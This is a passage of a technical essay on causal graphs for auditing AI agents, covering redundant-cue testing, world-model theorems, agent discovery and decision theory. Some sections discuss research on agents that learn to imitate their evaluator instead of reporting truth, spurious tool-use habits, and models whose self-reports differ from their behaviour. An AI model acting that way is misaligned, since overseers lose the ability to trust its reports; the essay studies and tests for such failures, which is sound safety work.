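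Günther and colleagues call the other difficulty the *support problem*. If session length causes complaints only after the first hour, and unflagged sessions never last that long, the unflagged records will show no link between length and complaints. The mechanism is the same in flagged and unflagged sessions, but the unflagged records contain no data from the range where it has an effect. Günther and colleagues therefore distinguish a graph of the relations visible in a given context from a graph of the mechanisms themselves. Their algorithm uses all the records for most tests and a single context's records where needed. It recovers the context's graph if the flag captures the relevant change. The agent that never explores creates its own support problem, because its log contains only one guess for each heater state.

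### Choosing a method for an agent's log

| Method | Main requirement | Use on an agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness | Unsafe with copies, deterministic policies or scores based on a match |
| Exact search | The true graph is the only sparsest one | Small graphs without copies |
| DGES | Few parents in each deterministic cluster | Totals and other summaries of several columns |
| Linear model with shared sources | Linear effects, usually non-Gaussian sources | Continuous quantities such as times and balances |
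| kOMB | Parity relations among a few variables | Scores based on a match, if the agent explores |
| Tests on merged variables | Groups known in advance | Copies, and summaries kept with their parts |
| Interventions only | Ability to set several variables at once | Agents in a simulator |

No method in the table is enough by itself for a typical agent log, because such a log contains copies, a computed score and a nearly deterministic policy. The auditor should first use her knowledge of the software to merge exact copies and specify the arrows that point into computed columns, so that the algorithm only has to learn the unknown part of the graph. If she can influence how the agent runs, the most valuable change is to have it choose a small share of its actions at random and to log the probability of each action. A missing edge at the agent's action or score is evidence of no effect only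 if the log has overlap and the method can detect joint effects.

Even a correct graph of the logged variables does not show which of them is an agent's decision. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. It uses this definition to give the first algorithm for discovering agents from data. A log of one fixed policy in one environment cannot show whether the policy would adapt, however many random actions the log contains.

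## Testing what a trained agent responds to

Correctly reading the incentives from a correct graph does not show what a particular trained agent does. In the heater example, there is no response incentive on the heater, yet training may produce an optimal policy that relies on the heater completely. Finding out whether a trained agent relies on the heater requires an experiment on that agent.

### Four policies with the same score

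Leaving out switch 2, which does nothing, reduces the sixteen optimal policies counted earlier to four. They differ only in what they guess when switch 1 and the heater disagree, so they come apart only when someone interferes with the heater:

| The agent guesses "warm" when | Nobody interferes | Heater disabled | Heater forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 is on | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The heater is on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
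| Both are on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Either is on | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

For example, when the heater is disabled, the room is cold nine times in ten. The agent that reads the switch still guesses "warm" half the time, so it scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5.

More training data would not separate the four policies, because the switch and the heater always agree in it. The policy that training produces depends on things the diagram leaves out, such as the network's starting weights and how easily it can read each input. The number of optimal policies grows quickly as more inputs are added that always agree. With k such on/off inputs, 2^k − 2 of their combinations never occur, and the agent can do anything in each. Three inputs allow 64 optimal policies, and four allow 16,384.

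### A test procedure

The table suggests a procedure for any agent whose inputs determine one another:

1. List the redundant inputs. The marks on the diagram show some of them, and the code may reveal others. The list should include features that nobody meant the agent to use, such as the formatting of a prompt.
2. Break each relation by intervention, so that inputs which always agreed now disagree.
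3. Record which input the agent follows, by comparing its decision with the one it makes when nobody interferes.

The agent's decision is usually more informative than the score. If the policy has no randomness, one trial with switch 1 on and the heater disabled shows what the agent does in that case, but it takes many trials to distinguish a score of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

Scores can also mislead, because they depend on how the experimenter breaks the relation. Suppose she leaves the heater working but falsifies the agent's reading of it, so that the reading is always "off". Every policy makes the same guesses as when the heater is disabled. But the room's temperature now follows switch 1, so the agent that reads the switch scores 0.9 and the agent that reads the heater scores 0.5. An agent that sees "switch on, heater off" should guess "cold" if the heater is broken and "warm" if the reading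 is false. No fixed rule gives the correct guess in both cases, so neither input is the right one to use in general.

Changing inputs one at a time can miss a response. If an agent takes a majority vote among three copies of a sensor, changing one copy never changes its decision, which could suggest that it ignores all three. The tester has to change two copies together to see that the agent uses them.

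The same test applies to the shutdown flag that copies a button's state. Before relying on the flag, an operator should set it while the button stays unpressed and check that the agent stops.

### Agents that learned a redundant cue

The early experiments used imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, in which case it will match the recordings almost perfectly but drive badly on the road.

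The light resembles the redundant heater, but the heater agent keeps its score of 0.9 until someone interferes, while simply putting the car on the road breaks the relation between the light and the expert's braking. The light now depends on the network's own braking, so a network that brakes only when the light is on never starts to brake.

To show that the problem occurs in realistic settings, de Haan and colleagues cite results by Wang and others from a near-photorealistic driving game. Two networks with the same architecture differed only in whether they saw the car's past positions:

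| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's behavior better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the stronger evidence.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simpler tasks by adding the previous action to the network's inputs. Their remedy resembles the procedure above. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every subset, and then run these policies to find which inputs lead to high rewards. In two control tasks, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of episodes. The remedy works less well when each input mixes several variables.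 When they scrambled the inputs of one task in this way, the reward fell from −137 to −145. They rejected the PC algorithm because it relies on faithfulness.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases of the problem in robotics, including policies that repeat their previous action and policies that follow the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one transfers to another. In the paper's robot system, part of the network can match its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs. More data cannot remove this kind of shortcut, just as it cannot distinguish the four heater policies.

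Language-model agents can pick up redundant cues too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. They attached a cue to every factual question and to no mathematics problem. The cue was therefore a function of the type of question, and the agent could choose its tool by reading either. To break the relation, they attached the cue to new mathematics problems and counted how often the agent searched the web:

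| Cue | DeepMath problems: with cue / without | GSM8K problems: with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer inside tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Imitation web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| The word "REFERENCE" in brackets | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

For agents trained without a cue, adding one raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points.

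Someone who checked only the final answers could easily miss this habit. With the web-index label, the agent searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems, yet its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. The training reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search did not lower the reward if the agent ignored the results. Policies with and without the habit earned nearly the same reward, much like the four heater policies.

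The habit also persisted when the training data contained some exceptions. When one in ten of the training questions with the answer-tag cue was a mathematics problem, the cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 12.1 points, compared with 21.7 when the relation was exact. The effect disappeared when the share reached three in ten. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a few exceptions have taught an agent to ignore a cue.

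Adding code-like cues to the mathematics problems had little effect. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at those problems, so it had no reliable tool use that a cue could trigger. The meaning of the cue also matters, since code-like cues raised searches on the factual questions by at most 3.5 points. Both explanations rest on one small model, two tasks and a single training run per condition, so they need replication.

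A penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary cut searches on the mathematics problems to 0.3% or less. A needless search, which had not affected the reward before, now lowered it.

A language model's own account of which cues matter may not describe its behaviour, although asking for one takes less work than running such tests. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) presents models with 500 constructed scenarios, measures separately which cues they can identify and which cues influence their judgments, and finds that the two often differ.

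### What a robust agent must have learned

An experimenter can give the agent different opportunities to adapt, and each answers a different question.

| Experiment | How the agent can adapt | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Break a relation without warning | It can't | Which inputs its present policy follows |
| Tell the agent what has changed | It picks a new policy without retraining | What it knows about the system |
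| Change the system and retrain | Training picks a new policy | What the training process optimises |

The tests so far belong in the first row. For the second row, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it copes with enough announced changes.

The theorem concerns *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as setting a switch to "off" or reversing it. A mixture of interventions applies each one with a stated probability. The experimenter may also hide some of the agent's observations. The theorem assumes that the decision does not influence the environment variables that affect utility, and that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. Under these assumptions, for almost all influence diagrams, the optimal policies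 under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of utility. The analyst must know the utility function but needs to observe only the agent's policies.

A version of the heater example shows how a bare guess can reveal a probability. Suppose switch 1 is on with probability 0.8, and the agent must guess whether the heater is on without seeing anything. The experimenter announces that she will leave the system alone with probability q and otherwise force the switch off. The heater is then on with probability 0.8q. The best guess is "off" for small q and "on" for large q, and it flips where

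0.8q = 0.5, so q = 0.625.

An analyst who doesn't know the 0.8 can try different values of q, find that the guess flips at q = 0.625, and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the switch were on less than half the time, the guess would never flip, and she would force the switch on instead.

The same method shows how the switch and heater are connected. The experimenter forces switch 1 on with probability q and otherwise forces the heater off. If the heater always comes on when the switch is on, it is on with probability q, and the agent's guess flips at q = 0.5. If the heater fails to come on one time in five, the guess flips at q = 0.625. Mixing "switch forced off" with "heater forced on" shows how often the heater comes on when the switch is off. The heater's probability of being on changes with the forced position of the switch, so the arrow runs from switch to heater.

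Real agents are not perfectly optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible, the analyst recovers an approximate model. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. In the example, an agent that may lose up to 0.05 in expected utility can flip anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the analyst would infer a probability between 0.76 and 0.84 for the switch.

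They also prove the converse: anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for each such change. Coping with these changes therefore requires the same information as knowing the causal model. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the theorem doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. It also lists an unsolved practical problem: how many experiments an analyst needs if she sees only individual actions and not the policy's exact probabilities.

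### The "almost all" clause

"Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all probabilities and utility values. The proof expresses each possible failure as a polynomial equation, as the measure-zero defence of faithfulness does. Models in which a switch fully determines whether a heater is on also have zero volume, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the method works for them.

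The calculation above shows that it does work, and the reason applies beyond this example. The proof uses faithfulness only for experiments that set every variable except one. In such experiments, the experimenter can produce "switch off, heater on" as easily as any other combination, and if a parent makes any difference to its child, that difference will appear for some setting of the other variables.

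The clause excludes some systems that designers build on purpose. One can learn nothing from an agent's policy about a variable that never affects which decision is best. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes only the spread of the utility and not its average. A more ordinary example is a flat bonus, such as an extra point the heater agent earns whenever a parcel arrives, whatever it guesses. Parcels are upstream of its utility, but its guesses would be the same if they arrived daily or never. Utility values drawn at random would almost never have this form, but designers often make a reward by adding separate terms together.

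Defined variables cause a more basic difficulty, because some of the required interventions are impossible. Suppose a diagram contains the opinions of two user groups, their polarisation, and the amount of news coverage. To learn whether coverage responds to polarisation or directly to the opinions, the method requires the agent's policy when both groups agree but polarisation is high. Nobody can create that situation, so no agent can be good or bad at handling it. The analyst can avoid the problem by removing polarisation from the list of nodes and calculating it from the opinions wherever it appears in a formula. The method can then recover a model of the remaining variables, which covers every change that someone could make.

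### Agents that pursue longer goals

The original theorem does not cover most robots and software agents, because their actions change the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequential tasks in which the decision affects utility through the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace announced changes with a variety of goals. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment, in which every state is reachable from every other, and receives a goal that may consist of up to n steps in sequence. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

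√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button turns a heater on with probability 0.8. The agent must commit to either "at most k successes in n presses" or "more than k". A competent agent changes its choice when k is near 0.8n, so the k at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. If the button always works, the error bound is zero because P(1 − P) is zero, so determinism again causes no problem.

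For n = 1 the formula gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals may contain no information about these probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions further. The agent may randomize its choices, and it has to perform well only on average over a set of test goals. Under partial observation, good average performance requires the agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for different predictions. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, the agent also isn't told which task it faces, so whatever it knows about the environment must be in its memory.

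These newer results recover how the state changes after an action, but Nayebi notes that this does not in general identify causal relations between parts of the *same* state. This limitation matters for deterministic relations. Suppose the state records both a switch and a heater, and the button always changes them together. The recovered model predicts this perfectly but doesn't show whether the switch controls the heater or the heater moves the switch. The original theorem could distinguish the two because it allows an outsider to jam the heater, whereas here the agent's own actions are the only interventions.

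Determinism helps with counterfactuals, however. Transition probabilities generally don't determine counterfactuals, as Nayebi proves. They do in an environment where each action has one certain result, because the probabilities then specify the function that gives the next state.

All these theorems require the agent to be competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent lacks the required competence on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would count as competent. An analyst who assumes competence without checking it could therefore recover a model of the wrong environment.

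### When the goal is also unknown

The inference so far depends on the analyst knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. If she is wrong about that, she will infer the wrong probability from the flip point. In the switch experiment, a flip at q = 0.625 implies a probability of 0.8 if the agent values all correct guesses equally. If it values a correct guess of "on" twice as much as a correct guess of "off", the same flip implies a probability of 0.53.

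Training does not guarantee that the agent has the intended goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. They prove that in such an environment, a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside those situations.

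Deterministic relations easily create this ambiguity. Suppose an agent is trained to report whether the heater is on, and its evaluator can see only switch 1. If the heater is on exactly when the switch is on throughout training, every evaluation is correct, and an agent that reports the heater's state gives the same answers as one that predicts the evaluator's verdict. If someone later jams the heater on with the switch off, the first agent reports "on" and the second reports "off".

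Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator is always right in training but wrong in some other situation, training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. They do not show how likely this is, and real training methods favour some policies over others. As with redundant inputs, the practical response is to break the relation in a test where someone knows the true state of the heater.

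### Discovering agents by intervention

Kenton and colleagues change the system and retrain, as in the third row of the earlier table, to find out which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They add a *mechanism* node for every variable, which represents how that variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An arrow from another mechanism to the policy means that the policy adapts when that mechanism changes.

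On the heater agent, the method works as follows:

1. Replace the heater with an air conditioner and retrain. The agent reverses its guesses, so the policy responds to the room's mechanism.
2. Make the score independent of the room and repeat the swap. The policy no longer has any reason to respond, so the agent cares about the room only because of the score.
3. Restore the score, then reward wrong guesses instead of right ones and retrain. The guesses reverse again. Nothing lies downstream of the score that could explain this, so the score matters to the agent for its own sake.
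4. Make the score independent of the guess. The policy stops responding to further changes, so it was adapting because of what the guess achieves.

Steps 3 and 4 identify the score as a utility and the guess as a decision. The algorithm runs these checks for every pair of mechanisms while holding all other mechanisms fixed.

Whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. Kenton and colleagues point out that an installed thermostat will not adapt if someone changes its heater into a cooler, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when its design process is included. Likewise, a trained policy whose weights no longer change is usually an agent only when its training process is included.

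The proof that the method finds the correct diagram relies on assumptions that deterministic relations can violate. One is that experimenters can make each variable any function of its parents. They can rewire a heater or rewrite the code that computes a reward, but they can't change the formula for an average, because the result would be a different variable.

Another assumption is that agents choose the best decision in every situation, including those that never occur. Of the four heater policies, only the one that reads the heater does this. Suppose training has instead produced the policy that reads switch 1. If an experimenter rewires the heater to switch 2 and retrains, the policy has to change, and the algorithm draws an arrow from the heater's wiring to the policy. Under the assumptions this arrow should be absent, because an agent that reads the heater can ignore how it is wired.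 Two training runs on the same system could also produce different policies by chance, which would look like a response to the experimenter's change. Training several agents in each condition makes this mistake less likely.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy for the recommender is to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. Kenton and colleagues use mechanism nodes to question this remedy. If developers build the model from past data on how users reacted to recommendations, a change in how people's opinions shift would change the model's predictions, and so the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not the model is built this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism.

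Drawing too few agents can cause a similar error. Some reinforcement learning systems have a *critic*, which predicts the reward of each action, and an *actor*, which chooses actions based on those predictions. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to influence the environment, because the critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. But the system as a whole does act to influence the environment, and the algorithm shows this by identifying the actor as a second agent.

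*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result depends on which mechanisms the analyst chooses to draw. In one example, whether essentially the same causal model contains an agent depends on whether it includes mechanism variables. The paper instead proposes a graded measure, based on how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal. Under such a measure, the four heater policies would look equally goal-directed in the training data, because they make identical guesses there.

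## Modelling agents that are copied or predicted

An AI agent is a program, so it can run in several places. A developer may deploy thousands of instances of one model, a tester may simulate an agent before releasing it, and a rival may predict what it will do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli expect AI systems to meet such situations often, because others can duplicate or inspect their code (*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, 2023). A diagram of such a situation needs a second node to represent the repeated computation behind the agent's decision. Whether the analyst treats the decision and its copy as one variable or two can change what the agent has reason to do.

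### Newcomb's problem in two diagrams

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. An agent sees a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. In a version from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent and its surroundings.

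In the first diagram, the agent's disposition, meaning the state of its code before the experiment, influences both the prediction and the decision D. The prediction fixes the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the decision fix the payoff U. The intervention do(D) cuts the arrow from disposition to decision and leaves the box alone. If p is the probability that the box is full, the expected payoffs are

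- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever p is.

The second diagram has a node C for the program's output on this problem. C determines both the prediction and the decision, so under do(C = one-box) the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000, while under do(C = two-box) the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the arrow from C to the prediction becomes noisy:

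- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff in this diagram as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the first diagram, the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes only p.

The two diagrams can have the same arrows, but they differ in which node the agent is supposed to set. A technician could perform either intervention, setting D by overriding the agent's output after the prediction, or C by rewriting the program before the predictor copies it. With a perfect predictor, "two-box, opaque box full" never occurs unless someone interferes, much like "switch 1 off, heater on" in the heater example. The first diagram correctly predicts the result of interfering. People who accept both calculations can still disagree about whether *choosing* is more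 like overriding the output or settling what the program returns.

### The two calculators

Yudkowsky argues for adding a node for an abstract computation even when the diagram already contains the agent's code. In his example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to work out 678 × 987. Someone inspects both machines transistor by transistor and confirms that they will multiply correctly. She has not done the calculation herself, but a reliable source tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks each equally likely.

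An ordinary causal diagram explains the similarity of the calculators by a common cause, such as the factory that made them. Once she has inspected both machines, their states block every path between the two displays, so the diagram implies that the displays are independent. The chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and a bet paying $100 if that happened would be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that no sensible person would pay even ten cents for it. The displays remain perfectly correlated for her, even though she knows everything about the hardware, because she is uncertain about arithmetic.

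If two people each add their own die roll to the same number from a sealed envelope, their totals are correlated, but anyone who knows that number learns nothing about one total from the other.

D-separation does not solve the problem. Each machine's state determines its display, so D-separation also implies that the displays are independent given the states. That is correct for the physical outcomes, since each display is then a constant. But D-separation assumes that the reasoner knows everything the observed variables determine, and here the reasoner knows a function's input but not its output. An auditor is often in the same position when she has a program's code and input but hasn't run it.

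Yudkowsky therefore adds an unobserved node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. She can now read any working calculator and predict what the others will show. The node is also useful when calculators make errors. In an example from a comment on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, two of three unreliable calculators show 17 and the third shows 18. If the answer was equally likely to be 17 or 18 beforehand, and each machine is right 90% of the time, the probability that it is 17 is now 90%. The node represents a reasoner's uncertainty, which follows the same rules as uncertainty about a cause. Yudkowsky does not claim that an abstract answer exists somewhere and physically affects the machines.

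Two programs can share a node if they always return the same answer, even if their code differs. For example, a shortcut formula for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 gives the same total as adding them one by one. If a predictor's method usually but not always gives the same answer as the agent, Yudkowsky recommends a separate node for the prediction, with a noisy arrow to it.

Two runs of the same agent can share an output node only if their inputs also match, including any random seed. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes with probability q, and the predictor runs a copy with a different seed. The two runs can now disagree, so they need separate output nodes, but they still share q. The expected payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The analyst should draw the policy as the shared node, since both runs use it.

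### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turn the shared node into a rule for making decisions. Their theory has two older rivals, and all three tell an agent to maximise expected utility but calculate it differently:

- **Evidential decision theory** conditions on the action: E[U | D = d].
- **Causal decision theory** intervenes on the action: E[U | do(D = d)].
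- **Functional decision theory** intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure: E[U | do(C = d)].

In Newcomb's problem, evidential and functional decision theory both favour one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $990,000 against $11,000 for two-boxing. The theories disagree when an action is correlated with something that does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A perfect and honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not.

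The letter is a collider, with arrows into it from the termites and from the prediction of her response. Once she has read it, paying would prove that the house is sound and refusing would prove that it is infested. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays. But her decision procedure affects whether the letter comes and has no effect on the termites. If the probability of termites is t, a policy of paying costs $1,000 whenever the house is sound, or $1,000(1 − t) on average, and prevents no damage. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse.

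An analyst can often check which arrows should leave C by asking what would change if someone rewrote the program before the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, rewriting the program would change the contents of the box. In the letter example, it would change the prediction but not whether there are termites.

### When the other action has probability zero

Conditioning raises a further problem for an agent that knows its own disposition. The conditional expectation E[U | D = d] is the probability-weighted sum of U over the cases in which D = d, divided by the total probability of those cases. If the agent is certain that it one-boxes, two-boxing has probability zero, and its expected utility is 0/0, which is undefined. The same problem arises for anyone who conditions on a deterministic disposition and then evaluates an action it rules out.

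Yudkowsky and Soares's version of evidential decision theory ignores actions the agent is certain it won't take. An agent that is certain it will take a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill therefore takes the $1, because it has no other action to compare.

A little noise makes the conditional expectation defined, but not necessarily useful. Suppose this agent takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disturbs its circuits, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. Its expected payoff conditional on taking the $100 is then a loss of $900. An evidential decision theorist with these beliefs keeps taking the $1 and will never learn from its records that this is a mistake.

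The source of the noise also matters in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor correctly predicts that a program will one-box, but the program's robot arm occasionally slips and takes both boxes. Given the program, a slip earns $1,001,000 and one-boxing earns $1,000,000, the same $1,000 advantage as in the first diagram. If the error instead occurs inside the computation, the predictor's copy makes it too, and two-boxing earns $1,000. Records of the two kinds of error would contain the same actions but very different payoffs.

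Interventions avoid the division by zero because do(D) and do(C) do not depend on how often the agent takes each action. They do require the analyst to know the mechanisms.

### The agent's model of its own future

Copies can also appear inside an agent. A chess player chooses a move by imagining how the game will continue, and the move then affects how the game actually continues. In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant describes an agent's model of the consequences as an abstract version of the actual future. This was part of why he developed factored space models.

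Suppose an agent controls a heater and forecasts whether the room will be above 20 degrees by noon. The forecast affects how the agent uses the heater, which affects the noon temperature. If the forecasts are always right, the forecast is also a function of the noon temperature, but drawing an arrow from the temperature to the forecast would create a loop, which a causal graph does not allow.

Garrabrant argues that such loops come from confusing a variable with a coarse version of it. Whether the temperature is above 20 degrees is a different variable from the exact temperature, because it contains less information. In his theory of time, a coarse version of a variable is never later than the full version, because it cannot depend on more factors. The coarse variable can therefore come before the agent's action and the exact temperature after it.

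One can also avoid the loop in an ordinary causal graph by drawing the forecast's real inputs, such as the morning temperature, as its parents. This is enough for most agents, because their forecasts are sometimes wrong and so are not exact functions of the future. Garrabrant accepts that real systems are seldom exactly deterministic, but says that some, such as two calculators, are effectively deterministic in a high-level model. The ordinary graph does not show that the forecast and the outcome are two descriptions of one thing.

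For a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant suggests a single variable that affects both how the boxes are filled and what the agent chooses. The problem seems circular only because the logical order of the facts differs from their order in time. A real loop could arise if the agent can also simulate the predictor, because it could then read the prediction and do the opposite. Garrabrant answers that an agent cannot hold a complete record of its own computation inside that computation, so any prediction it reads must leave out some detail.

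In the same interview, he says that if X and X′ are copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable depends on. That seems right if X and X′ both stand for the value a program returns, but too strong if they stand for two machines' printouts, since someone could alter one without altering the other.

### Objections to the shared node

Causal decision theorists reply that the agent cannot change what is already in the opaque box. The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what would happen if that box were empty and the agent took only that box. The natural answer is that the agent would get nothing, and the predictor would have made one of its occasional mistakes. Two-boxing also *dominates* one-boxing, since it pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

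Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance depends on what is held fixed. Holding the box's contents fixed while changing the action means imagining that a reliable predictor fails exactly when the agent makes this choice. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong sum while the rules of arithmetic stay the same.

They also describe a case in which this way of imagining leads to a bad decision. Death perfectly predicts whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. The man values survival at $1,000,000, and for $1 he can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, so he calculates that one of the two cities already offers at least a 50% chance. He turns down the coin, even though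 he believes he will certainly die without it. This is a strong reply because the man does badly by the standard of his own beliefs, whatever one thinks about Newcomb's problem.

A different objection is that agents who follow functional decision theory do better only on some measures of performance. Schwarz considers someone who is already being blackmailed and could escape ruin by paying $1. Under functional decision theory, it can be rational for her to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. But she is already being blackmailed, and people in her position do better if they pay. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agents by their average outcomes across situations, including those their dispositions keep them out of. Schwarz accepts that this is a reasonable comparison for an engineer choosing what to build, but denies that it settles what is rational for someone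 already facing blackmail.

Agents that model both decisions as one shared node do not always do better on average either. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If one node represents both decisions, choosing not to have children probably means that he was never born. He therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist in his place has none and is happier.

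Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves, not on which theory it follows. They admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, if a game punishes anyone who acts as one particular agent would, the payoff depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses.

The most technical objection concerns the meaning of do(C). If the program in fact returns "one-box", then "the program returns two-box" is a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. Schwarz adds that nobody has explained how much else should change when we suppose that the program gives a different answer in this problem, such as whether its answer to a similar problem should change too.

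Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an unsolved technical problem, and point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to make such reasoning precise, one using graphs and the other using proof search. With a graph, the calculation avoids the contradiction because do(C) replaces one equation. The hard part is then drawing the graph, since someone must decide which arrows leave C.

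No known method finds those arrows from raw data. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this the theory's biggest open problem. It is less serious for a software auditor, who can compare the code and inputs of two programs directly. If both match, she can tell without collecting any data that the outputs match too.

Schwarz also questions whether agents need the shared node to cooperate. Suppose two clones each get 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 10 years. A selfish causal decision theorist confesses. A causal decision theorist who cares equally about both sentences wants the lowest total, which is 2 years if both stay silent and 10 years otherwise, so staying silent is never worse than confessing. Such concern for others would be enough for cooperation in many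 real situations, though Schwarz accepts that an agent with this concern would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

### Mechanised causal graphs

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced a notation that can represent all these theories. Its *mechanised* graphs contain mechanism nodes like those that Kenton and colleagues use to discover agents. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, written Π here, which specifies what the agent would do for each observation.

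MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with an arrow from Π to the predictor's mechanism. They classify decision theories by two choices. The first is whether the agent evaluates single decisions given what it has observed, O, or evaluates whole decision rules without conditioning on O, which they call *updateless*. The second is whether it conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes logically. A physical intervention on Π changes how the code runs on one machine, while a logical intervention changes how it runs everywhere.

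The theories also differ on two other problems. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside both boxes, and the predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with the same code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

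| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U \| D, O] | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Causal | E[U \| do(D), O] | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
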